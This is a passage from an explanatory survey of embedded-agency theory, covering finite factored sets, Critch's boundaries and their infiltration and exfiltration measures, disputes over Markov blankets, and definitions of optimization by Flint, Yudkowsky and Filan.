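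MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets*, the transcript of a talk by Garrabrant, has a larger example based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. Each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The starting state of each cell is a factor, so a cell's state after one step has a history of nine starting cells, and after two steps it has a history of 25. Two cells in the same row are orthogonal after one step if they are at least three columns apart. If they are two columns apart, their histories share three starting cells.

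In the factored set, a cell at step one is before a cell at step two only if the first is near enough to affect the second, whereas by clock time every cell at step one is earlier than every cell at step two. Garrabrant compares histories to past light cones in physics, which contain everything that could have influenced an event.

### The fundamental theorem

Orthogonality can also depend on what one already knows. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024), a later restatement of the theory, uses the example of two independent coin tosses. The first toss has only itself in its history. Once someone learns that the tosses match, the first toss depends on the second, and its history includes both.

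The *conditional history* of $X$ given an event $E$ is the smallest set of factors that determines the value of $X$ within $E$ and stays independent of the remaining factors once $E$ is known. $X$ and $Y$ are orthogonal given $Z$, written $X\perp Y\mid Z$, if their conditional histories are disjoint for each possible value of $Z$.

The fundamental theorem connects this definition to statistics. A probability distribution $P$ fits the factored set if its factors are independent, so that the probability of an element is the product of the probabilities of its value on each factor. The theorem states that $X\perp Y\mid Z$ if and only if, for every distribution $P$ that fits and all values $x$, $y$ and $z$,

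$$P(x\cap z)\,P(y\cap z)=P(x\cap y\cap z)\,P(z)$$

This equation means that $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given $Z$. Garrabrant proves the theorem by assigning a polynomial to each event. Independence becomes an equation between polynomials, and breaking these polynomials into irreducible ones shows which factors each variable depends on.

Independence under a single distribution is not enough to show orthogonality. If both coins are fair, the first toss is independent of whether the tosses match, although the match depends on both coins. If the second coin instead lands heads 51% of the time, the two are no longer independent, because a match is slightly more likely when the first coin lands heads. (The 2024 paper biases the first coin, but that alone would leave the two independent.) Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two variables remain independent under all sufficiently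 small changes to some distribution, they must be orthogonal.

### A time order from two variables

Suppose that many repetitions of an experiment produce two bits with these probabilities:

| | $Y=0$ | $Y=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X=0$ | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| $X=1$ | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The bits are not independent, since independence would give the outcome 00 a probability of $0.60\times0.56=0.336$. In Pearl's approach, the first bit may affect the second, the second may affect the first, or a third variable may affect both, and two variables aren't enough to tell which.

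Garrabrant also considers $V$, the variable that records whether the bits match. Here $X$ is independent of $V$, because the bits match 80% of the time whether the first bit is 0 or 1. Treating this independence as orthogonality is enough to show that $X$ is strictly before $Y$.

The conclusion has to hold for any process that could have produced the data, including one with unobserved details. Garrabrant therefore considers every *model* of the data, meaning a factored set with a function from its elements to the observed outcomes. Let $H_X$, $H_Y$ and $H_V$ be the histories of $X$, $Y$ and $V$ in any model where $X$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $V$ can take both values.

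1. $H_X$ and $H_V$ have no factor in common, and $H_V$ is not empty.
2. Anyone who knows $Y$ and $V$ can work out $X$, so $H_X\subseteq H_Y\cup H_V$. Since $H_X$ shares nothing with $H_V$, it lies entirely inside $H_Y$.
3. Anyone who knows $X$ and $Y$ can work out $V$, so by the same reasoning $H_V$ lies inside $H_Y$.
4. $H_Y$ therefore contains all of $H_X$ and at least one more factor, which comes from $H_V$.

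The probabilities fit a noisy telephone line that transmits the first bit and flips one bit in five. But the argument works only if the line is equally likely to flip a zero or a one. If it flipped zeros more often, $X$ would no longer be independent of $V$, and the first step would fail. The theory's advantage over Pearl's in the two-variable case thus depends on a fairly special pattern in the data. According to MIRI's transcript, Pearl's method can also sometimes infer an order that factored sets can't, because it assumes more about the variables.

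Garrabrant interprets the same result as a way to tell basic concepts from derived ones. Suppose a symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. It can also be described by its digit and whether it is "grue", meaning a green 0 or a blue 1. Either description identifies the symbol. But colour is independent of the digit and grueness generally is not, so colour comes before grueness in the theory.

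In a longer example, Garrabrant uses conditional orthogonality to infer the temporal order of three bits. His model has twelve elements but only eight observable outcomes, which illustrates why he allows models to include detail that isn't observed. He left open whether any algorithm can always determine if a temporal order follows from a set of orthogonality facts.

### Uses for embedded agents

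Garrabrant was more interested in using factored sets to model agents than in inferring time from data. He described the applications to agents as speculative and expected some to be dead ends. He precisely defined observation, counterfactability and conditional time, which compares the histories of two partitions given an event. He did not develop any of these definitions into a decision theory.

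**Embedded observations.** Let $A$ be a partition whose parts are the agent's options, and let $W$ record everything the agent cares about. The agent *observes* an event $E$ if $A$ is orthogonal to whether $E$ happens, and $A$ is also orthogonal to $W$ given that $E$ does not happen. Its choice then can't affect whether $E$ happens, and if $E$ doesn't happen, its choice doesn't affect anything it cares about. The agent can therefore safely assume $E$ when it chooses.

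This excludes two cases in which an agent seems to see something. In Gary Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can look into both boxes, but what it sees depends on a prediction of its choice, so the first condition fails. In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if it lands tails. On heads, the predictor pays the agent a larger sum if the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that sees tails does not observe the result in Garrabrant's sense, because its choice affects what it receives on heads.

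To observe a whole partition, an agent must be divisible into subagents that each observe one part. The agent that sees the weather before deciding about its umbrella can be divided this way. Its situation has three factors: the weather, its plan for rain and its plan for sun. If the sun shines, the plan for rain has no effect on what happens, so the subagent that chooses this plan can assume rain. Likewise, the subagent that chooses the plan for sun can assume sun.

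**Counterfactability.** In a factored set, one thing can be changed while everything else stays the same by changing some factors and leaving the rest. This is well defined for a partition $X$ only if the value of $X$ fixes every factor in its history. Garrabrant calls such a partition *counterfactable*. If the factors are two coin tosses, "the first coin landed heads" is counterfactable, but "the coins match" isn't, because supposing that they had not matched doesn't specify which coin to turn over.

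Sometimes the missing detail doesn't matter. If $W$ records only whether a bell rings, and the bell rings exactly when the coins match, turning over either coin has the same effect on $W$. Garrabrant calls a partition like this counterfactable *relative to* $W$.

The definition explains why some counterfactuals seem clear and others vague, but it does not solve the five-and-ten problem. The agent's source code determines which bill it takes, so a set containing only logically consistent outcomes has no element in which the agent takes the other bill. A modeller would have to add such an element, and the theory gives no rule for what should happen in it.

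If one partition is a coarser version of another, its history is contained in the other's, so a rough description of an outcome is never later than the outcome itself. Garrabrant proposes that this could avoid a causal loop when an agent bases a decision on a model of its effects. The model, as a rough description of the effects, could come before the decision, and the decision before the effects. This requires the model to depend only on factors already in the decision's history.

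Filan objected that predictions can be wrong, in which case the agent's model is not a function of what actually happens. Garrabrant agreed that a noisy prediction would not have this exact relation to the outcome, but said that a high-level description may still treat two things as exact copies, as it would with two calculators. The proposal remained a suggestion, with no worked decision problem.

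A two-factor model of a set of worlds is in effect a Cartesian frame, except that it does not record which factor is the agent and which is the environment. A three-factor model can represent an agent as one factor and a team that includes the agent as a pair of factors. Garrabrant concluded that factored sets keep many of the benefits of frames and can also represent time, which frames mostly fail to do. The agent's free choice is still an assumption, now represented as a factor.

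### Causality between levels of description

The 2024 paper develops the theory for variables at different levels of description. The temperature of a gas, for example, is a function of the energies of its particles. Causal graphs handle such relationships badly. Garrabrant and colleagues show why with the example of a list of numbers $\vec X$, their mean $Y$ and a noisy measurement of the mean, $Z=Y+N$.

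Once the mean is known, the individual numbers give no further information about the measurement, so $\vec X$ and $Z$ are independent given $Y$. Once the individual numbers are known, the mean gives no further information about the measurement, so $Y$ and $Z$ are independent given $\vec X$. In a causal graph, these two facts together would imply that $Z$ is independent of both $\vec X$ and $Y$, which is false. So no causal graph represents exactly the independences that hold.

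A factored set can represent the numbers, their mean and a noisy measurement of the mean if it has one factor for each number and one for the noise. The numbers and their mean then have the same history, and both are strictly before the measurement. Given the mean, the measurement's history contains only the noise, so the measurement is orthogonal to the individual numbers. A thermometer reading can thus come after both the temperature and the particle energies, without having to decide which is the real cause.

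The paper also shows how to convert any causal graph on finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, into a factored set. For a graph in which rain affects whether the pavement is wet, the factors are whether it rains, whether the pavement would be wet if it rained, and whether it would be wet if it didn't. Two variables from the graph are orthogonal exactly when the graph implies that they are independent, and one is strictly before another exactly when a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. Factored sets also cover some distributions that no graph fits.

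The main theorem restates the one from 2021 in new language, with a more elegant proof. The paper mentions agents only as a direction for further work, suggesting that the theory might help describe systems whose actions result from their own model of the consequences.

### Limits of the theory

The restriction to finite sets is serious, because the fundamental theorem can fail when the set is infinite. Suppose there are infinitely many bits, each of them a factor, and consider whether all the bits are 0 and whether all are 1. In any distribution that makes the bits independent, at least one of these events has probability zero, so the two events are always independent of each other. Yet both depend on every bit, so it would make little sense to call them orthogonal.

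Even the definition of history can fail when there are infinitely many factors. For example, the bits after the first hundred are enough to determine whether an infinite sequence contains finitely many 1s, but so are the bits after the first million, and there is no smallest sufficient set. Garrabrant conjectured that the theorem still holds for finitely many factors with infinitely many values each. He hoped that an infinite version could describe continuous time, but the 2024 paper still assumes finite sets.

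If the coins are fair, so that 00, 01, 10 and 11 are equally likely, $X$ is independent of $Y$ and also of $V$. If both relations were orthogonality, $X$ would be orthogonal to $Y$ and $V$ together. But $Y$ and $V$ determine $X$, so $X$ would have to be constant. Treating every independence in the data as orthogonality therefore leads to a contradiction.

This matters for embedded agents because Garrabrant had hoped to infer a causal order among mathematical facts from the probabilities that logical induction assigns to them. He expected four equally likely possibilities to come up often in that setting, and thought the theory was far from ready for it. In the interview with Filan, he suggested adding symmetries to a factored set, such as a rule that two factors are interchangeable, but he did not know whether the fundamental theorem would still hold.

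The theory also only partly explains where the factorization comes from. During the talk that MIRI published, David Spivak asked from the audience how Garrabrant could know the structure of the Game of Life example. Garrabrant answered that he had defined it, and that the same set had an enormous number of other factorizations. Every distribution also has a trivial model with a single factor, in which no two variables that can vary are orthogonal and none comes strictly before another.

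Data can rule out some of these models, as in the two-bit example. But when Filan asked how someone could find the factors of their own life, which can't be rerun many times, Garrabrant said the method makes most sense for an experiment repeated a very large number of times. An embedded agent usually has no data from so many repetitions of its own situation, so in the proposed uses the model's builder still has to choose the factors.

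## Boundaries: the agent as a region with limited information flow

Anyone can write a Cartesian frame in which the atmosphere is an agent, and the builder of a factored set has to choose its factors. Neither theory shows where in the world an agent is. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, looks for the answer in the flow of information. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, starts from cell membranes, fences around yards and national borders, each of which separates the inside of a living system from the outside. He defines a living system as a part of the world with three properties:

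- It has a boundary that approximately separates its interior, which he calls the *viscera*, from everything else.
- The boundary has active features, which carry influence outward, and passive features, which carry influence inward.
- The boundary and viscera together make decisions that keep all these properties in place.

Critch avoids the word "agent" because many living systems are not very agentic. But he expects the definition to help with problems about agents, including counterfactuals in decision theory and the design of AI systems that leave people's boundaries intact.

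### Markov blankets

Critch's technical name for a boundary is an "approximate directed Markov blanket". A Markov blanket is a set of variables whose values, once known, make the inside of a system independent of the outside. The term comes from Pearl's work on causal graphs in the 1980s. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard construction, in which a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

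The last group is easy to overlook, but the blanket needs it. Suppose either a burglar or an earthquake can set off an alarm. Someone who hears the alarm and then learns of an earthquake has less reason to suspect a burglar. Knowing about the alarm therefore doesn't make the burglary independent of the earthquake, so the burglary's blanket has to include both the alarm and the earthquake.

Critch's blankets are directed because he measures inward and outward influence separately. Ordinary conditional independence is symmetric, so if the inside is independent of the outside given the blanket, the outside is also independent of the inside. Garrabrant commented on the post that he had been thinking about boundaries symmetrically and that Critch had shown him how much this mistake mattered.

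### Infiltration and exfiltration

Critch treats the world as a chain of states in which the next state depends only on the current one. He splits the state at time $t$ into four parts without losing any detail: the viscera $V_t$, the active boundary $A_t$, the passive boundary $P_t$ and the environment $E_t$. When a lamp shines on a person, the lamp is in the environment, the eyes are in the passive boundary and the brain is in the viscera. With a perfect boundary, the environment has no direct effect on the viscera or active boundary, and the viscera have no direct effect on the environment or passive boundary.

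Two quantities measure how far a system falls short of this:

$$\text{Infil}(\phi)=\text{Agg}_{t}\;\text{Mut}\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t\mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big)$$

$$\text{Exfil}(\phi)=\text{Agg}_{t}\;\text{Mut}\big((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});\,V_t\mid A_t,P_t,E_t\big)$$

$\text{Mut}(X;Y\mid Z)$ is the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ for someone who already knows $Z$. $\phi$ is a probability distribution over histories of the world, and $\text{Agg}$ combines the values for different times, for example by taking their average or maximum. *Infiltration* is the information that the environment gives about the system's next viscera and active boundary, beyond what the system's present viscera and boundary give. *Exfiltration* is the information that the viscera give about the next environment and passive boundary, beyond what the present environment and boundary give.

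A toy model of a computer behind a firewall has four bits, one for each part. The memory is the viscera, the incoming and outgoing ports are the boundary, and the network is the environment. All four bits start as independent tosses of a fair coin. At each step, the incoming port copies the network's bit, the memory copies the incoming port's bit, the outgoing port copies the memory's bit, and the network copies the outgoing port's bit.

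With one leak added, electrical interference has a one-in-ten chance of flipping the bit being written to memory whenever the network's bit is 1. The four bits remain independent and fair at every step, so one calculation covers all times.

1. The next outgoing bit is a copy of the present memory, which is among the things already known. Only the next memory bit can carry extra information about the network.
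2. Without the leak, the next memory bit would equal the present incoming bit. The two differ only after a flip, which happens 5% of the time overall. The uncertainty about whether a flip occurs is 0.286 bits.
3. For someone who knows the network's bit, no uncertainty remains if the bit is 0. If it is 1, the chance of a flip is 10%, and the uncertainty is 0.469 bits. The average is 0.234 bits.
4. Infiltration is the difference, about 0.052 bits per step.

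Exfiltration is zero because the next network bit and incoming bit are copies of bits outside the memory. If the memory instead interfered with the network in the same way, the values of infiltration and exfiltration would be swapped.

| System | Infiltration | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|
| No leak | 0 | 0 |
| Network can flip the memory's next bit | 0.052 bits | 0 |
| Memory can flip the network's next bit | 0 | 0.052 bits |

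Even without a leak, the memory receives the network's full bit two steps later, but infiltration is still zero because the bit comes through the port. Infiltration therefore depends on the route information takes, not on the total amount that enters.

The result also depends on $\phi$. If all four bits start at 0, they stay at 0 and the interference never occurs, so infiltration is zero even though the hardware is still faulty. A low value may mean only that the histories considered rarely or never trigger the fault.

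### Approximate boundaries and the decision to keep them

Real boundaries leak. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a plain-language account of Critch's idea, gives the example of airborne viruses, which affect people in ways they can't control. Organisms try to reduce this leakage. For example, a bacterium takes in substances through gates and ion channels, and a person who suspects that someone can predict them may take evasive action.

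Infiltration is a number, so boundaries come in degrees. This partly answers a reader of Critch's post who asked at what age a child has full boundaries, and how to describe a dying person who loses agency over several years. Infiltration can take intermediate values in both cases, but someone must first specify which variables belong to the child or the dying person.

The third property in Critch's definition concerns decisions. A *decision rule* is any function

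$$r:V\times A\times P\to\Delta(V\times A)$$

that takes the present viscera and boundary and gives probabilities for the next viscera and active boundary. The rule ignores the environment, whereas the true probabilities may depend on it. Critch measures the resulting *description error*, for instance by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts another. With this choice, the error of the best possible rule at a given time is exactly the infiltration at that time. The best rule for the leaky computer always predicts a 5% chance of a flip, when the true chance is either 0 or 10%, and its average error is again 0.052 bits.

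If a rule fits well over a long period, infiltration must have stayed small, and the system's own choices can't have stopped the rule from describing what it does next. Critch admits that this is somewhat circular, since the system survives as a decision-maker by preserving the particular sense in which it makes decisions. Description error measures only how well the rule predicts the system, so a system that decides badly can still have a rule that fits.

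The environment has a matching *situation rule*, which predicts the next environment and passive boundary without using information about the viscera. It works perfectly only when exfiltration is zero. Critch suggests that a living system has a niche when exfiltration stays fairly low and the environment and passive boundary don't invalidate the situation rule. For the system to survive, both the decision rule and the situation rule must stay roughly valid.

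A system may also decide to open its boundary. In Critch's example, two single-celled paramecia exchange DNA. If each opens its boundary because of its own decision rule, the DNA crosses both boundaries without violating either. Critch speculates that respect for boundaries tends to emerge as a norm in colonies of living systems, because very different parties could agree on the concepts of mutual information and causation. He thinks there may be a theorem here but doesn't state one.

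*Formalizing «Boundaries»* simplifies this by defining a violation as infiltration across a person's Markov blanket. This leaves out some harms, such as a manipulative message that arrives through the eyes and ears and so causes no infiltration. One commenter objected that it doesn't help much to know that an attack can come only through the expected channels. Critch's version, which depends on whether the crossing respects the system's decision rule, fits such cases better but gives no formula for a violation.

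The definition may also include too much. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* gives the example of a rock, which has a reasonably clear boundary but nobody would sensibly call an agent. The requirement to make decisions does not exclude the rock, because any function of the right form counts as a decision rule, including one that predicts no change, and that rule describes a rock well.

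### Agents that move

A Markov blanket is usually a fixed set of variables, whereas agents move around and exchange matter with their surroundings. Demski (2023) argued in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* that this makes blankets unsuitable as boundaries, and credited the argument to Sam Eisenstat. An earlier summary of his view, *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, gives the example of a grasshopper that may hop left or right depending on what it senses, in a world modeled with one variable for each small region of space at each moment.

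1. The model allows for both hops, so the grasshopper may occupy either of two landing places.
2. A blanket around both places always encloses some empty air.
3. A blanket around only one place misses the grasshopper whenever it hops to the other.
4. Waiting to see which way it hops doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of the model before anyone learns the values of its variables. Once all the values are known, every set of variables is trivially a blanket, since there is nothing left to learn.

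A Markov blanket works for something that stays still or follows a predictable path, but almost anything worth calling an agent changes course in response to its surroundings. Demski considered a model with one variable for the agent at each moment, wherever the agent is, but objected that anyone who builds such a model has already identified the agent and no longer needs a blanket to find it.

John Wentworth, who also uses Markov blankets in his work on agents, answered that Demski's definition was too narrow. Demski had assumed a *structural* blanket, a set of nodes that cuts a causal graph in two. In general, a blanket can be any random variable that makes one group of variables independent of another. The variable can be a complicated function of the whole physical state, such as the temperature at the surface of the grasshopper's body. As the grasshopper moves, the variable depends on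 different regions of space, but its definition stays the same.

Wentworth still thought the argument showed that the simplest approach lacks some account of where the agent is. Demski now disagreed, writing that someone can know that skin temperature, lighting and similar variables form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. He marked the post as no longer endorsed. He later replaced that label with a note that he had wrongly assumed a neat relation between blankets and a causal model, and he added "Unless they're non-causal" to the title.

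Demski reported that Eisenstat was somewhat satisfied with Wentworth's reply but thought it raised many further questions. A drawback of the broader definition is that an arbitrary random variable need not have inputs and outputs. A blanket built from a causal graph has them, and Critch needs them for his active and passive boundaries. A participant suggested recovering them with a high-level causal model in which each intervention on the physical details corresponds to an intervention on the agent's variables, but nobody in the discussion worked this out.

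Critch's definition already allows some movement, because its four parts are functions of the full world state and need not be separate regions of space. In 2022, Garrabrant wanted to go further and replace physical nodes with features of the world throughout, but he noted that finite factored sets could not yet represent the direction of information flow. He also doubted that every part of a boundary is either active or passive. Critch proposed settling each case with the Shapley value, a method for dividing credit among joint contributors. Garrabrant replied that both sides, or neither, may seem to control some parts. But the two agreed to distinguish boundaries, which subdivide physical space, from frames, which factor a space of features.

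### A modelling tool or a real edge

Markov blankets had already caused a dispute in the philosophy of mind. The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses them in his free energy principle, according to which self-organising systems persist by minimising free energy, an upper limit on how surprising a system's sensations are under its model of the world. Friston divides the world into internal, active, sensory and external states, much as Critch does, though Critch noticed the similarity only after his second draft. Critch rejects the idea that organisms minimise free energy, partly because he thinks many of them settle for good enough.

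Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish two uses of the term "Markov blanket". *Pearl blankets* are features of a scientist's model that summarise which variables are independent. *Friston blankets* are supposed to be real boundaries in the world, like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues accept the first use, but argue that the second depends on philosophical assumptions beyond the mathematics, and that Friston's followers often slide from one use to the other.

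Bruineberg and colleagues' main example is a simulation that Friston published in 2013. Particles move through a "primordial soup" under short-range forces and gather into a blob. Friston then recorded which particles affected each other electrochemically, labelled the eight most densely connected as internal, and used the standard method to find their blanket. The blanket particles surround the internal ones like a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising when particles affect only their neighbours. They object that Friston gave no reason for leaving out the Newtonian forces in the same simulation, and that he assumed the number of internal particles.

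A blanket can also include objects outside the agent's body, as the knee-jerk reflex shows. Either a doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's brain can activate the spinal neurons that make the leg kick. The command's blanket includes the spinal activity it causes and also the hammer, because the hammer is another cause of that activity. If we treat the blanket as a physical boundary, the hammer is part of the patient's boundary. Counting the spinal neurons as internal doesn't help, because someone else could move the leg by kicking it, and that kick would then be in the blanket.

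The blanket also depends on how detailed the model is. The hammer strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine, and a model that includes these steps has a different blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that nobody can simply detect a blanket and take it as the system's boundary. Critch's measure has the same difficulty, because someone has to propose a division into four parts before anyone can compute its infiltration.

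The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 35 commentaries, together with a response from Bruineberg, Dołęga and Dewhurst, *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022). Some commentators went further than the original article. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that even if Friston blankets are a legitimate theoretical construct, they don't do what supporters of the free energy principle expect of them. The philosopher Andy Clark had accepted in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that biological agents have neither a unique nor a stationary blanket, and he counted this in favour of his view that minds can extend beyond the body. On that view, Bruineberg and colleagues are right about the variety of blankets, but the variety is not a problem.

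Two commentaries question whether living things have Markov blankets. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, argue that organisms and their surroundings constantly affect each other, which creates widespread dependence and makes blankets highly unusual. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022), in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, see little reason to expect the inside and outside to be independent given only the present state of the senses and actions, but find that, under mild assumptions, they are independent given the whole history of those states.

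Memory explains the difference. If a person sees a flash of lightning that also scorches a tree, their memory and the scorch mark remain correlated long after their eyes have returned to normal. The past states of the eyes can account for this correlation, though the present state doesn't. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) had already developed "causal blankets" from histories by grouping together all pasts that lead to the same predictions about the future. This grouping gives the simplest summary of the past that loses no predictive power. If some variables are unobserved, the groups capture only predictive relationships and may not show what would happen under an intervention.

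Critch's formula avoids the memory problem in another way. Infiltration measures only the information that the environment adds about the system's *next* state, beyond what the system's present viscera already provide. The scorched tree adds nothing to what the person's memory already holds, so the correlation between the tree and the memory doesn't count as a leak.

### Attempts to compute boundaries

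*Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) treats the existence of a Markov blanket as a matter of degree. It assigns each point in space a density between 0 and 1, which measures how independent inside and outside are given a local blanket. Infiltration is also a matter of degree, but its values are assigned to a proposed division of the world instead of to points in space.

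Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, wrote a program that looks for agents in unlabelled data, with no prior list of which variables belong together. He tested it on simulated agents, each a simple controller in a shared environment. The program works as follows:

1. It discards variables that hardly change.
2. It groups the rest into clusters of variables with high mutual information.
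3. It tests whether each cluster's next internal state is independent of the next external state, given the cluster's present state, up to a small tolerance $\varepsilon$.
4. If the test fails, it reduces the number of clusters and tries again.
5. Once the clusters pass, it labels each of their variables as sensory, active or internal.

The tolerance is necessary because every real boundary lets some information through, and an agent with no exchange could not learn or communicate. But the program quickly merges agents that share resources or otherwise interact. Zarncke accepts that such agents are not causally independent, yet these are the cases in which an observer would most want to tell them apart. Variables that rarely changed were also likely to be mislabeled, so he rewrote the simulated agents to avoid rare changes. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how well the program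 would work on data that nobody had adapted to it.

The program also treated several solar panels in different places as one agent, because they responded to sunlight in exactly the same way. Zarncke found this counterintuitive at first but came to think it made sense. The case resembles that of the two robots with identical code, which might count as one agent or two. Critch discusses a similar case in functional decision theory, where an agent regards everything that runs its algorithm as itself. He points out that this moves the problem from physical space to a space of algorithms, where the agent must still decide which algorithms are similar enough to count as the same.

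Zarncke says that his method can't yet find agents in real-world data. It needs many samples, its computation grows steeply with the number of variables, and an unobserved common cause can make it put a boundary in the wrong place. Because it relies on observation alone, it also can't tell a lasting separation from one that happened to hold during the recording. Researchers at Google DeepMind (2022) proposed using experiments instead. They define agents as systems that adapt their behaviour when the effects of their actions change, and their algorithms test for this by intervening. This test would exclude the rock, but it requires an experimenter who can change how the system's actions affect the world.

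A working draft, *Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), addresses how much detail a model should include. Its method searches for the level of description at which the present state has the most informative effect on what follows, and separately reconstructs which parts influence which. The draft argues that in systems under selection pressure, Markov blankets form at this same level. If that is right, modellers would have a non-arbitrary way to choose the level of detail on which blankets depend, at least for systems shaped by evolution or a similar process.

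## Optimization defined without an agent

Measuring how much a boundary leaks requires first specifying which variables belong to the agent. Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, tries to avoid that step. He describes the whole physical system, including both what does the optimizing and what is being optimized, and asks only where the system tends to go. Demski and Garrabrant's work inspired the essay, and Flint reads the problems they describe as pitfalls of starting from an "optimizer" separate from what it optimizes.

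### The definition

A system's *configuration space* is the set of all possible arrangements of its parts. An *optimizing system* tends to move from anywhere in a large region of this space, the *basin of attraction*, into a much smaller region, the *target set*, even if something disturbs it on the way. Its *robustness* is the range of disturbances, in kind and size, that leave this tendency intact.

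In symbols, let $\Phi_t(x)$ be the configuration that the system reaches at time $t$ after starting from $x$. For a basin $B$ and a target set $T$, the definition requires that

$$T\subset B,\qquad |T|\ll|B|,\qquad \Phi_t(x)\in T\ \text{ for every } x\in B \text{ once } t \text{ is large enough.}$$

A disturbance moves the system to another configuration on its way to $T$. If that configuration is still in $B$, the system reaches $T$ anyway, so the clause about disturbances is redundant, as a reviewer of the essay pointed out. Such a target set is called an attractor in dynamical systems theory, and Flint acknowledges the connection.

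| System | Basin | Target set | Recovers from | Does not recover from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Ball anywhere in the valley | Ball at the bottom | A push | A change of shape from ball to cube |
| Tree in fertile soil | Any living tree, from the seed up | Tree at full size, whatever its branches look like | Loss of a branch, or of the whole trunk | Damage to the DNA in all its cells |
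| Program computing $\sqrt2$ | Running program with a suitable estimate in memory | Estimate equal to $\sqrt2$ | A new value written over the estimate | Scrambled code |
| People building a house | Builders with materials, food and a blueprint | House that matches the blueprint | Removal of some walls overnight | Destruction of the materials |

The program illustrates the definition. It holds an estimate $x$ and moves it downhill on the curve $(x^2-2)^2$, which is zero at $\sqrt2$. Each step replaces $x$ with $x-0.001\cdot4x(x^2-2)$, so an estimate of 1 becomes 1.004, and later steps bring it closer to $\sqrt2$. If someone changes the estimate to 5 mid-run, the next step gives 4.54, and later steps bring it back towards $\sqrt2$. Most programs would crash or return a wrong answer after such interference.

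The basin is smaller than Flint says, since he includes every number the computer can represent. An estimate of $-1$ leads to $-\sqrt2$, where the curve is also zero. At exactly 0 the slope is zero and the program stops. From 100, each step overshoots further than the last. Any estimate above 0 and below about 15 leads to $\sqrt2$. This fits Flint's general point that every basin has an edge, and he says that a system "dies" when pushed beyond it.

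Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree, so even a ball rolling downhill counts as a weak case. Adding a robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, since the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise stop it. It also makes the system fragile in new ways, because one flipped bit in the robot's memory may disable it or make it send the ball to the top instead. Flint calls a system *retargetable* if a microscopic change gives it a different target set, and suggests that this property may indicate something like an agent.

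The tree is a less intuitive example of an optimizing system, because no part of it does the optimizing while another part is optimized. It still gathers resources and repairs itself more flexibly than any machine of 2020. Its DNA can't be singled out as the optimizer, since every cell has its own copy and no copy does anything without the rest of the cell. Billiard balls in motion do not form an optimizing system, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite is not one either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

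The same reviewer thought that learning is the most important feature of agents and that the definition leaves it out. Unlike a ball, an agent can steer many possible worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer added that runaway global warming would also be optimizing by Flint's standard.

### Optimization power in bits

An older measure starts from what an agent wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all the possible outcomes $S$ by preference, count those at least as good as the actual outcome $s$, and compare this with the total:

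$$\text{OP}(s)=\log_2\frac{|S|}{|\{s'\in S:\ s'\succeq s\}|}$$

Ten books can stand on a shelf in $10!=3{,}628{,}800$ orders. If someone wants them in alphabetical order and they end up that way, the outcome is one order in 3,628,800, or 21.8 bits of optimization. If the person only wants the atlas at the left end, one order in ten is good enough, and the same arrangement counts as 3.3 bits.

The measure doesn't account for effort. A machine that shuffled the books until they were in order would also score 21.8 bits, and early critics complained that the formula leaves out the number of attempts. The measure also depends on what would have happened otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this explicit with a default probability distribution over outcomes, which can represent what happens if the agent does nothing. If there was an even chance that the books were already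 in order, the result scores one bit.

Yudkowsky's measure depends on how improbable the final outcome is, while Flint's definition depends on what the system would do if disturbed. A single lucky shuffle that puts a shelf of books in order scores high on Yudkowsky's measure, but the shelf is not an optimizing system under Flint's definition, because if someone then swapped two books, they would stay swapped.

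### The bottle cap

In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), Daniel Filan argued against definitions by which a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. A bottle cap meets these definitions for the amount of water in the bottle, although it is only a rigid object designed to keep water in. Filan conceded that Yudkowsky could exclude the cap, because calling it a rigid object is simpler than describing it in terms of goals. He therefore gave his liver as a second counterexample. It is complicated, and he would earn no money without it, but it isn't trying to increase his bank balance.

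In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan later argued that the same test can also miss something that is optimizing. Suppose a heater keeps a room at 20 degrees, and an identical backup would switch on if it failed. Removing the first heater wouldn't change the temperature, so by the test the first heater wasn't optimizing.

Flint gives two reasons why a capped bottle of water is not an optimizing system. The water starts and stays inside the bottle, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and if a molecule gets out, nothing brings it back. A person earning money within an economy is an optimizing system, and the liver is necessary for it, but Flint rejects the question of whether the liver is the part that optimizes. He compares it to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

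This deals with both examples, but Filan wanted a definition that could be checked against a program's source code before the program runs, because he worried that someone might train a program that does its own optimization without anyone noticing. Flint's definition concerns behaviour, including behaviour under disturbances that may never occur. In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had developed the kind of definition he wanted.

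### The choice of states and targets

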